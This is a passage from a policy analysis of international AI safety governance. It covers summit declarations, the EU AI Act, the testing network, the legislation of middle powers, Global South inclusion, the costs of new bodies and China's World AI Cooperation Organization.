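### India and the summit agenda

A summit's host chooses the themes before most other governments see a text. India named its summit after AI's "impact", and months before the summit the Atlantic Council contrasted that choice with Bletchley's focus on safety. Indian officials then chaired all seven working groups, each with co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*.

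*From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) describes how the agenda at the New Delhi summit moved further towards spreading AI and using it for development. But India probably did not cause the turn away from safety. The word "safety" was already missing from the titles of the Seoul and Paris summits, and Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* treats New Delhi as a continuation of Paris. Another host would probably have given safety about as little attention.

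India's influence is easier to see in the details of the declaration. Governments took note of a charter on wider access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy, and a network of institutions that use AI in science. Another host is unlikely to have chosen the same set. However, "taking note" of an initiative does not commit a government to anything.

The other signatories had little chance to change the wording at the summit itself. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that went to EU governments on 10 February, six days before the summit opened. The final text, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade reproduces, differs only in spelling, grammar, punctuation and the list of endorsers, so any government that influenced the text must have done so before 10 February. India then delayed the declaration to get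 more signatories, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. The delay brought in more names but did not change the substance.

### Writing drafts and chairing meetings

Any UN member can propose a resolution and look for support. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) describes how China promoted the General Assembly's July 2024 resolution on cooperation in AI capacity-building. The Assembly had already linked AI to capacity-building in a resolution that March, so the idea would have been in a UN text without China's efforts, but there might well have been no separate resolution about it.

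A smaller country can see and comment on a draft through its bloc. According to the Council of the EU (2025), member states authorised the European Commission in December 2024 to negotiate the Paris statement for them. The Commission then discussed drafts with them on 14, 21 and 31 January, and sent them the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit. The Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists written comments from Austria dated 31 January. Austria therefore had a draft to read and someone to send its objections to, which many signatories lacked. This is good evidence that Austria was included, but it doesn't prove that its comments changed the text.

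A chair can decide whether to go ahead when a powerful member objects. When South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025, the United States stayed away from the leaders' summit in Johannesburg and declined to join the declaration, but most other members adopted it. The declaration calls for "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI and for help with skills and infrastructure. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* calls this a diplomatic triumph for the Global South and names India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia as its co-authors.

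South Africa probably had less influence on the G20 declaration than it appears. Developing countries had held the G20 chair for several years in a row, so a text about development was likely whichever country was in charge. South Africa's government plausibly made a difference by pursuing a joint declaration after the United States refused to join, when a more cautious chair might have given up. That influence may not last, because the United States took over the chair for 2026 and planned to make AI a focus of its own summit.

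Turobov, Coyle and Harding argue in *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025) that power over AI governance comes more from convening the discussion than from monopolising the technology. The cases of India and South Africa suggest that convening gives a country power over the wording of declarations, but not over the models themselves, since neither declaration requires developers to do anything.

### Singapore and the test methods

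Singapore has about six million people and no frontier developer, yet its institute has helped lead all of the Network's published joint tests. Without Singapore, Britain or Japan could have organised something similar, but the tests in ten languages would probably have been smaller or later, and the methods that other institutes learned from them would have been different.

No law gives Singapore this role. Schwab and colleagues found that it publishes detailed testing methods at home but does not require anyone to follow them. Its AI Verify framework, one of the few government toolkits that name specific technical attacks, is voluntary. The researchers found only one firm commitment, which was the government's own promise to test frontier models. Singapore's influence abroad therefore depends on whether other institutes find its methods useful.

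*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) offers a theory of why taking part might give a country influence. Outsiders can't easily see what an AI system can do, so the United States and China can't reliably check each other's claims. Countries that run trusted audits and certification could then gain influence as go-betweens. Singapore looks well placed to do this because it hosts research centres from Google and Meta as well as Alibaba and Huawei. So far, however, it has tested models with a group that excludes China, which falls well short of checking one rival's claims for the other.

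Few countries could copy Singapore's role. The Atlas Institute (2025) cites Singapore's exceptional wealth, efficiency and geopolitical position, but thinks other middle powers could find narrower roles in regulation or specialised research. Singapore's role is also limited. Joint tests affect how governments measure a model, but even with better methods, the developer would still decide whether to release it.

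### The EU and its market

The EU can regulate any developer that wants to sell in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of such models must run adversarial tests on them and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

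Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or remove it from the European market, and impose fines. The EU signed all four summit texts, but these powers do not depend on its having done so.

Without the EU's rules, developers would still face some similar duties. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the EU can take a model off the market, which is a much stronger power than requiring developers to publish.

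It is less certain whether European rules change models used elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing arguments. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra safety documents only for Europe. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a separate model for each market costs too much to build, so other countries get the safer version too. The second argument seems right for changes made during training. It is weaker for filters and monitoring, which a company can switch on for one region.

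The EU's system also has gaps. The most detailed requirements are in the code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. The law requires developers to test their models but does not require an outsider to take part.

### The United States and China

The American refusal to sign the Paris text seems to have had little effect on its content, and France went ahead without the Americans. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, a draft from 30 January barely mentioned AI's risks, and American officials already looked unlikely to sign it.

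The New Delhi text suits the United States much better. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and governments promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". The United States endorsed it, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Arab News, *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that the United States may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation.

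India may have written the summit's text to win an American signature. If so, the United States gained influence over it by refusing to sign in Paris a year earlier. No published draft proves this. India also had its own reason to ask little of signatories, since undemanding language attracts more of them. CPPR's *India AI Summit* credits the summit's opt-in design with letting nearly 100 countries engage without agreeing on a binding text.

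The United States also got results outside the declaration. During the summit it issued a separate statement with India that promised a business-friendly approach, and India joined the chip alliance Pax Silica, as Fortune reported. American export controls have had a more direct effect, and a larger one than any summit declaration. Since 2022, the government has restricted sales of advanced chips in several rounds, under presidents of both parties. These rules have kept buyers in China and elsewhere from getting chips they could otherwise have bought.

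China's influence comes partly from models that anyone can download. Cai and Guan note that DeepSeek releases models under a licence with few commercial restrictions, while Meta's licence for Llama limits use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A ministry that builds a service on a Chinese model inherits the developer's decisions about what the model refuses to do, regardless of which agreements China has signed. Huawei and Alibaba also supply computing power across Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa.

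Much of this influence belongs to companies, which don't always do what their governments want. But both governments can regulate their companies, and no other government can regulate so many of the leading developers.

### What twenty middle powers have put into law

Countries without a frontier developer could try to gain influence through their own laws. Schwab and colleagues searched for such laws in nineteen countries and the EU, up to 30 July 2026. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test models or check claims about them, bans, and duties to report serious incidents. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents.

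Only 85 of these, or 22%, are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed. The EU has 26 of the binding ones and Brazil has 18, together more than half, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own.

The gap is widest in testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and most of the 136 let the organisation check its own model or system. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But in their detailed results they also say that Article 30 of South Korea's AI law applies to the company that built the model, so Korea looks like at least a partial exception.

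Bans rarely deal with the worst dangers. Of 127 bans, 90 cover a use of AI, such as making certain sexual images, and 24 cover a capability. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than half of the 127 don't specify how to detect a violation.

These results count against the idea that countries that participate more in international AI governance have more power over developers. Britain has the highest participation score in the same study and twelve binding provisions, but none of them imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Japan also scores high and has no binding provisions. Brazil has a much lower participation score but more binding law than either country, although that law mostly concerns courts, elections and crime.

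Counting binding laws understates what some governments can do. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores central bank guidance risks its licence. The comparison also favours the EU somewhat, because the researchers based their categories partly on EU law.

### Can middle powers constrain frontier developers?

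In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht says he thinks middle powers mostly can't influence American and Chinese companies, and he criticises AI safety advocates who try to do so through European laws, UN campaigns and treaties. If a European rule became a real burden, he argues, the developer would ask the American government for help, and Europe would have to fear retaliation. The UN has no power to impose a rule that a major power opposes.

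Leicht argues that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over," partly because of timing. He thinks the EU could shape data protection worldwide because officials worked out the details before many politicians were paying attention. Presidents and voters now pay attention to AI, so companies and governments resist much earlier.

He also thinks the attempt does harm. In the United States, it lets opponents dismiss safety rules as a European import. It also requires middle powers to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause when they have urgent problems of their own. He thinks they should prepare for AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and for a world in which income moves from their workers to American AI companies that they can't tax.

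Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have largely made this change already. Most of their rules apply to the people and organisations that use AI, such as banks, online platforms and government departments, which they can reach through existing regulators. Schwab and colleagues think these governments can also do more without waiting for a treaty. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on its findings. Parliaments could give the others similar powers. Several large economies could also agree on what evidence a supplier must provide before their governments buy a model.

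This answers the charge that middle powers are wasting their effort, but much of Leicht's main point still holds. Rules for banks and ministries don't determine what a frontier company trains. Giving Britain's institute the power to act on a bad test result might, but only if Britain were willing to lose access to the model or quarrel with Washington.

Leicht's case is strongest against declarations and treaties, which the United States can refuse without losing much. It is weaker against the EU, and he calls the safety chapter of its code of practice a very effective tool. The disagreement is over whether the Commission could make a developer change or delay a model when both the company and the American government object. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little evidence either way.

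Other proposals start with economic strength. Under a plan published by Forethought, a research organisation, middle powers would insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies and keep as much economic and military leverage as they can. Leicht has moved in a similar direction, proposing in a podcast episode presented by Reed that a group of allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That would give them the kind of influence the United States has now, but few countries outside such a group could afford to do the same.

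### Four kinds of country in the Global South

The middle-power debate leaves out most poor countries. A July 2026 study by Cai and Guan of Fudan University in Shanghai covers more of them. It sorts countries by what they can do and by what they want from AI governance.

| Type | Capability | Main approach | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Use AI for farming, health and education | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal |
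| Rule-balancing | Medium | Keep options open through flexible regional rules | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Build computing power and promote their own rules | Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| External-embedding | Weak | Adopt models from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Pacific island states, Caribbean countries |

The study traces the differences to four asymmetries, starting with infrastructure. It cites a count of 4,438 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. This count ignores their size, and elsewhere the study gives an American total of more than 5,400 from another source, but no plausible correction would close the gap. About 93% of people in high-income countries are online, against 27% in low-income ones.

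Capital and models are also concentrated. American companies attracted $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment in 2025, or 83%. Cai and Guan argue that countries with this much investment can turn their companies' safety practices into standards that others follow. The figures show that investment is concentrated, but not that it lets countries set standards.

The third asymmetry is regulatory. Europe's market rules, American chip controls and Chinese technology all put pressure on countries that had no part in designing them. Many of these countries combine influences from all three, for example with a data law modelled on Europe's, American cloud services and Chinese equipment, and their regulators have to deal with any conflicts. The evidence for this describes policies but doesn't measure how much each country had to change.

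Cai and Guan argue that poorer countries have more say in forums whose decisions are less binding, such as the UN General Assembly. Chip controls fit this argument well, since the United States decides them alone. Technical standards, which they also mention, fit less well, because ISO standards are voluntary and each participating country has a vote. The argument is plausible but unproven, because the study doesn't count successful proposals in binding or non-binding forums.

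Some of the labels are debatable too. Cai and Guan class Kenya as development-first despite its strict AI bill and its membership of the testing Network, though they allow for mixed cases. They also doubt that the Global South will soon act as a single force, and expect looser cooperation on subjects such as affordable computing power and data in local languages. Their view fits the G77's difficulty in agreeing on anything more demanding than access and money.

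### How to measure influence

Researchers could check whether a government's proposals appear in the final text. The Paris statement would be a good place to start, because the leaked draft is from 30 January, Austria commented the next day, and the final version reached EU governments on 4 February. A researcher would list Austria's requests, remove any that the draft already met, and look for the rest in the final version.

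Finding one of Austria's requests in the text would still not be enough to show that Austria had influence. If Germany and Spain had asked for the same change, it would probably have happened without Austria. The researcher would also need the other governments' comments, or interviews with the French officials who drafted the text. If only Austria had made the request and it appeared in the text days later, that would be strong evidence.

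Tracing influence through documents would miss some of the most important influence. A host that expects the United States to object to a clause may leave it out of the first draft, and no document would then record an American request. Tracing would therefore tend to understate the influence of the most powerful countries. Interviews could help, although officials have reasons to exaggerate their own role.

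Most published work compares finished texts. Turobov and colleagues used a language model to sort documents from the African Union, APEC, ASEAN and the G20 by theme, then checked the quotations by hand and mapped the links between themes. All four groups prioritized the same ten themes, which included skills, work, gender equality and climate but not safety. The groups may have influenced one another, but the overlap could also come from shared members or shared problems.

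*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* draws on public documents and direct observation of UN and military AI meetings. It concludes that governments still make the decisive choices in setting agendas and in negotiating and carrying out agreements, even where companies and civil society groups take part. This finding compares governments with other participants, so it doesn't show which governments have more influence than others.

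Dates can rule out some claims of influence. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) asked whether the New Delhi declaration would shape the UN's first Global Dialogue that July. The declaration and the chairs' summary of the Dialogue share a concern with access to computing power and skills. This is poor evidence of India's influence, because the General Assembly had put capacity gaps on the Dialogue's agenda in August 2025, six months before the New Delhi summit.

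Joint tests leave a clearer trail than declarations, as with the fraud tasks that Kenya's institute wrote.

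## How could more countries be included, and at what cost?

More countries could take a useful part in AI safety governance for fairly little money if organisers sent out drafts early, paid for travel and helped neighbouring countries share testing staff. Including every country in every body would have much larger drawbacks, mainly that the bodies would work more slowly and find it harder to keep information secret.

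### The case for small groups

A small group can start quickly. The Network ran its first joint test six months after its founders signed the Seoul statement. Governments at the UN promised a scientific panel in September 2024 and received the panel's first report 21 months later.

Small groups also find it easier to keep secrets. Suppose every government that receives a dangerous test result has a 1% chance of leaking it, whatever the others do. If n governments receive the result, then:

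chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each government with access to confidential test results independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten governments and about 86% with 193. The 1% is illustrative, and a large body could reduce the risk by keeping its results within a small technical team. Still, a developer has good reason to show an unreleased model to two institutes rather than to the whole UN.

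Cooperation also depends on trust. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a paper for the think tank Brookings, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies, because a wider group has less common ground. They think coalitions should start with the countries whose agreement is essential and then grow. For example, little can happen on military AI until the United States and China agree.

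But they favour many overlapping bodies over one small club that runs everything. Their model is the internet, which has no central government and keeps working when one connection fails. If one forum stalls, another can carry on, and governments can see which approaches work. They think a single global body would be premature while the technology changes so fast.

The Network's record suggests that it can keep working when a member doesn't take part. The other nine members ran the third joint test without the American institute. The Network has been much less successful at expanding, and has had the same ten members since its launch in November 2024.

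Overlap between forums also favours governments with enough officials to staff them all. Kerry and colleagues concede that engineers had to add security to the internet later, which is an uncomfortable precedent for models that might help someone build a weapon.

### The case for universal bodies

UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued the opposite in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN's High-level Advisory Body made a similar argument in 2024, citing its count of 118 absent countries when it called for UN bodies that every member could join.

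The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for a UN-centred system that covers every country, because models and data cross borders and no country can avoid the risks or contain them with its own rules. It cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Those figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news coverage, so part of the rise reflects more reporting. Most of the incidents also have little to do with frontier models.

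Bodies open to all countries have drawn wide attendance, with 163 delegations at the UN's first Dialogue. They can also act over a powerful country's objection. The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel despite American opposition, which a group that needs every member's agreement could not have done.

The UN has not yet produced any rules for AI, so the argument that governments obey rules they helped to make remains untested in this area.

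One sensible approach is to let the task determine which countries take part. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), which analyses 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, recommends cooperating field by field instead of first agreeing on broad principles. For safety, that could mean that a few institutes test unreleased models, while every country can use the methods and join a system for reporting incidents. The main difficulty is deciding which tasks to leave to small groups and which to open to every country. At present, the members of the small groups mostly decide this themselves.

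### Regional bodies

Regional bodies reach many countries cheaply, and governments seem more willing to sign what their neighbours have written. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the declaration on AI from an African summit in Rwanda in April 2025. Only twelve African countries signed the New Delhi declaration ten months later.

The declaration came with a proposed $60 billion fund for new companies and infrastructure. The African Union also has a non-binding continental AI strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in 2024. The strategy sorts risks into four groups: environmental damage, such as data centres' water use; bias and misuse of data; wider effects such as unemployment; and threats to African values and knowledge. As Okolo and Raji describe them, none of the four focuses on weapons or loss of control.

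ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024, when it had ten members. The guide includes case studies and a risk assessment template, so companies and ministries can start using it immediately. Okolo and Raji expect differences in wealth and readiness among the members to slow its adoption. In 2025, ASEAN governments agreed to set up a regional AI safety network. Singapore, an ASEAN member, helps lead the international joint tests and could pass its methods on to neighbours that the larger Network has never admitted.

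Latin American ministers met in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024, and a working group led by Chile proposed an intergovernmental council on AI for the region. The council could give its members a common position and perhaps eventually a shared testing team.

The Commonwealth, a group of 56 countries, most of them once under British rule, set up an AI consortium in 2023. Rwanda leads it with eleven other countries, including Fiji, the Bahamas and Seychelles, which rarely get a leading role elsewhere. The consortium runs an AI academy and a programme for start-ups, so it mostly builds skills.

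So far, the main evidence of an effect is that governments agree on documents. The EU is the only regional body with a recorded role in the Network's joint tests.

### Sharing an institute

The EU's AI Office is the existing example of a pooled institute. The EU's 27 member states pay for it through a common budget, share one seat in the Network, and benefit from a team that ran models in one of the joint tests.

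Other regions could copy this at modest cost. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) put the American institute's budget at $10 million and the British one's at £100 million. Ten countries sharing an institute like the American one would each have paid about $1 million a year. Testing has probably become more expensive since then.

The partners would have to agree on where the staff work, which models they test first and who sees a worrying result, which may be harder than raising the money. The EU already had a common budget and AI law, which the African Union and ASEAN lack.

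Countries could also share only the equipment. Kenya's institute, for example, could use guaranteed time on a regional computing cluster to run its own fraud tasks on a new model without waiting for Singapore.

### Training officials

Training is the most common offer to poorer countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that developing countries were offered 5,000 specialised AI training places at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. That would be about 37 places for each of the G77's 134 members if they were divided evenly. The World Bank and Japan have made similar offers.

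Smaller organisations work more directly on governance. Okolo and Raji mention AI Safety Asia, which teaches civil servants the basics they need to write policy. They also mention the Global Center on AI Governance, which opened in South Africa in 2024 and does policy research across Africa.

It's hard to tell how well these courses work, because the number of places offered doesn't show whether graduates later drafted a law, joined a negotiation or tested a model. Graduates may also move abroad, as 42% of top-tier AI talent does, according to an estimate cited by Okolo and Raji. And a government that pays for a course, whether in Shanghai or Tokyo, can use it to teach its own approach.

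### UN money, travel and seats

The Advisory Body wanted a global fund for AI and a network of training centres as well as new forums. Guterres then gave the General Assembly a report on ways to pay for capacity-building through voluntary contributions. A fund paid for this way could in principle serve every developing country, but donors would decide each year how much it could do.

Curl illustrates the danger of relying on donors with the World Health Organization, which gets more than three-quarters of its budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought it was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency because it feared upsetting China. Curl recommends that an AI organisation be able to do its core work even if every donor withdrew. The UN's Panel and Dialogue partly meet this standard, but travel for poorer delegations depends on donations.

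Travel is cheap enough that funding it need not be left to chance. At an assumed $5,000 a person, sending two officials from each of the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count to a meeting would cost about $1.2 million. Switzerland expects to spend about 6 million francs on its 2027 summit, so paying for all these officials would add less than a fifth to that cost. Funding would help officials attend, but those who first see the text on arrival can't do much at the meeting.

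The UN works in six languages, but Portuguese isn't one of them, so officials from Mozambique have to negotiate in a second language. Machine translation makes drafts easier to read, but a person should still check any important clause, given the errors the UN Panel found in Tigrinya.

Observer seats cost the host almost nothing. Observers can usually follow the work and comment but not vote, so a seat is most useful while the members are still writing the text. Ghana and Cameroon became observers on the Council of Europe's AI committee after its members had finished the text.

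Rotating seats give countries real power for a limited time. When developing countries held the G20 chair several years in a row, the group put more emphasis on development in its texts. Rotation would work less well for testing. If a Latin American seat in the Network passed from Brazil to Chile after two years, the trained staff and equipment would stay in Brazil.

### What a new organisation would cost

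Curl compared the budgets of 20 existing international organisations to estimate what an AI organisation would cost each year.

| Main job | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
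| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion |

The cost ranges are wide and date from 2024. Sharing the benefits of AI, which is much of what the G77 asks for, would cost about 200 times as much as a scientific report. Rich governments can therefore afford to include everyone in the science and the talks, and may prefer to do so partly because it costs so little.

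Curl thinks political reluctance is a bigger obstacle to enforcement than money is. Governments that control chips or models have little reason to hand that control to an organisation.

Membership fees don't have to shut out poor countries. CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member one vote regardless of how much it pays, and it suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis. Developers could pay as well. If the 45 or so companies able to build their own foundation models each paid $200,000 a year for an audit, an international AI safety organisation would earn about $9 million a year, enough to fund a modest scientific body. But governments, including the American government, would first have to make the audits compulsory.

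### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone furthest towards creating a new body. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A year later, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. The signatories include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

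MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African and twelve Asian signatories, along with Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. According to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the day after the signing, so many of those attending did not sign.

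Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight countries that soon followed, signing at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that there were 38 founding members by 9 November. That is about a fifth of UN members.

China had just become the first country to ratify the agreement, which needs three ratifications to take effect. The legal scholar Magliveras (2026) thinks this low threshold will let the organisation start early, but warns that it could have very few members at first.

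Any state may apply, and the Council, in which all members sit, decides whether to admit it. The Council can also let non-members in as observers. It tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could be enough, which is less than half the membership. (Magliveras gives 13 votes for the original 29 members, but the rule requires 14 if everyone at the smallest valid meeting votes.)

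Members will pay yearly dues on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, which has a special class for the least developed countries. The organisation may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves. In principle, compulsory dues give it steadier funding than the voluntary contributions that pay for poorer delegations' travel to the UN's AI meetings.

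The design is attractive for inclusion because it gives small countries votes in a standing body, which no AI summit has done. But Magliveras describes the organisation as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. Most members probably had as little to do with its founding text as the late signatories had with the New Delhi text.

Its value for safety is much less clear. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and its purposes include dealing with AI risks as well as widening access and cooperation. China says the organisation will focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. One contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of comments by European researchers, calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful". Another thinks outsiders are wrong to treat the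 organisation mainly as a rule-maker, since governance is only one part of its work.

Kenya has signed the agreement and belongs to the Network. If the new organisation starts testing models, Kenyan officials could be among the few people who know how both groups work.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the aim on 30 November 2026. The compact has no text or signatories so far. The leaders' summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

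*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the AI companies, and called the four principles the start of a conversation, according to the transcript in the MP Liam Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

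The G20 is a promising size for including more countries. Both the United States and China belong to it, unlike the Network or the G7. Its members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, so about half of the UN's members would be represented, either by their own seat or through a bloc. Bangladesh, Peru and the Philippines would not be represented unless Britain invited them.

Agreement will still be hard because the G20 normally works by consensus. The United States stayed out of the G20's 2025 declaration and could easily see a compact with independent checks as the kind of global governance it rejects.

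Countries outside the G20 have a particular reason to want a say on the fourth guardrail. Burnham told the committee that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". If developers then released fewer models that anyone can download, countries without early access would lose the models they can now test themselves.

Britain has already chosen the four principles, and its AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. This gives Britain the usual advantage of writing the first draft, but it also has almost a year before the Manchester summit, which is plenty of time to ask governments outside the G20 for comments on the draft.

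Burnham also offered other countries the institute's skills in testing frontier models. In the announcement, he didn't name the countries or say who would pay. The offer could be more useful than the compact to a government with no testers of its own.

### More than names on a list

Okolo and Raji want countries of the Global Majority to help start governance efforts, rather than being "invited to participate on the sidelines" or signing agreements that others have drafted. Their concern applies to the New Delhi declaration, where late signatures added names but changed nothing of substance.

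They first recommend that national governments pay for AI policy centres at local universities, fellowships for officials and independent think tanks, so that ministers have someone to consult before a negotiation. They also recommend regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, which would train people and contribute their work to international talks.

To pay for this, Okolo and Raji propose dedicated funds for travel, research and carrying out policies. They also suggest AI development bonds, which a specialised body would sell to investors to finance research and development. Bonds might suit a data centre that earns money, but they are a poor way to fund a negotiating team, because investors want repayment and a better treaty clause brings in no revenue.

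Okolo and Raji mostly ask the excluded countries to fund their own inclusion. That would keep them independent of donors, but the least represented governments also tend to have the least to spend. It would be fairer if hosts paid for attendance and translation and each government paid for its own experts.

They recommend rotating the leadership and giving regional working groups real power over decisions. They cite the G7 and G20 as models, although the G7 only rotates its chair among its own seven members. Rotation helps excluded countries only if the group first lets them in. Their advice is easier to follow in technical standards, where any country's standards body can join. Countries could form working groups on shared problems, such as running AI with a poor internet connection, and bring a joint draft to the committee.

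They also want clear measures of inclusion, regular reviews and a way for governments to complain when a process shuts them out. All three would be cheap, and they would address the objection most directly if the measures covered drafting as well as attendance. A host could publish the date each government received the first draft, how many of its officials had their travel paid, and which of its proposals reached the final text. A government that signed the text but had no part in drafting it could then cite these records in a complaint.
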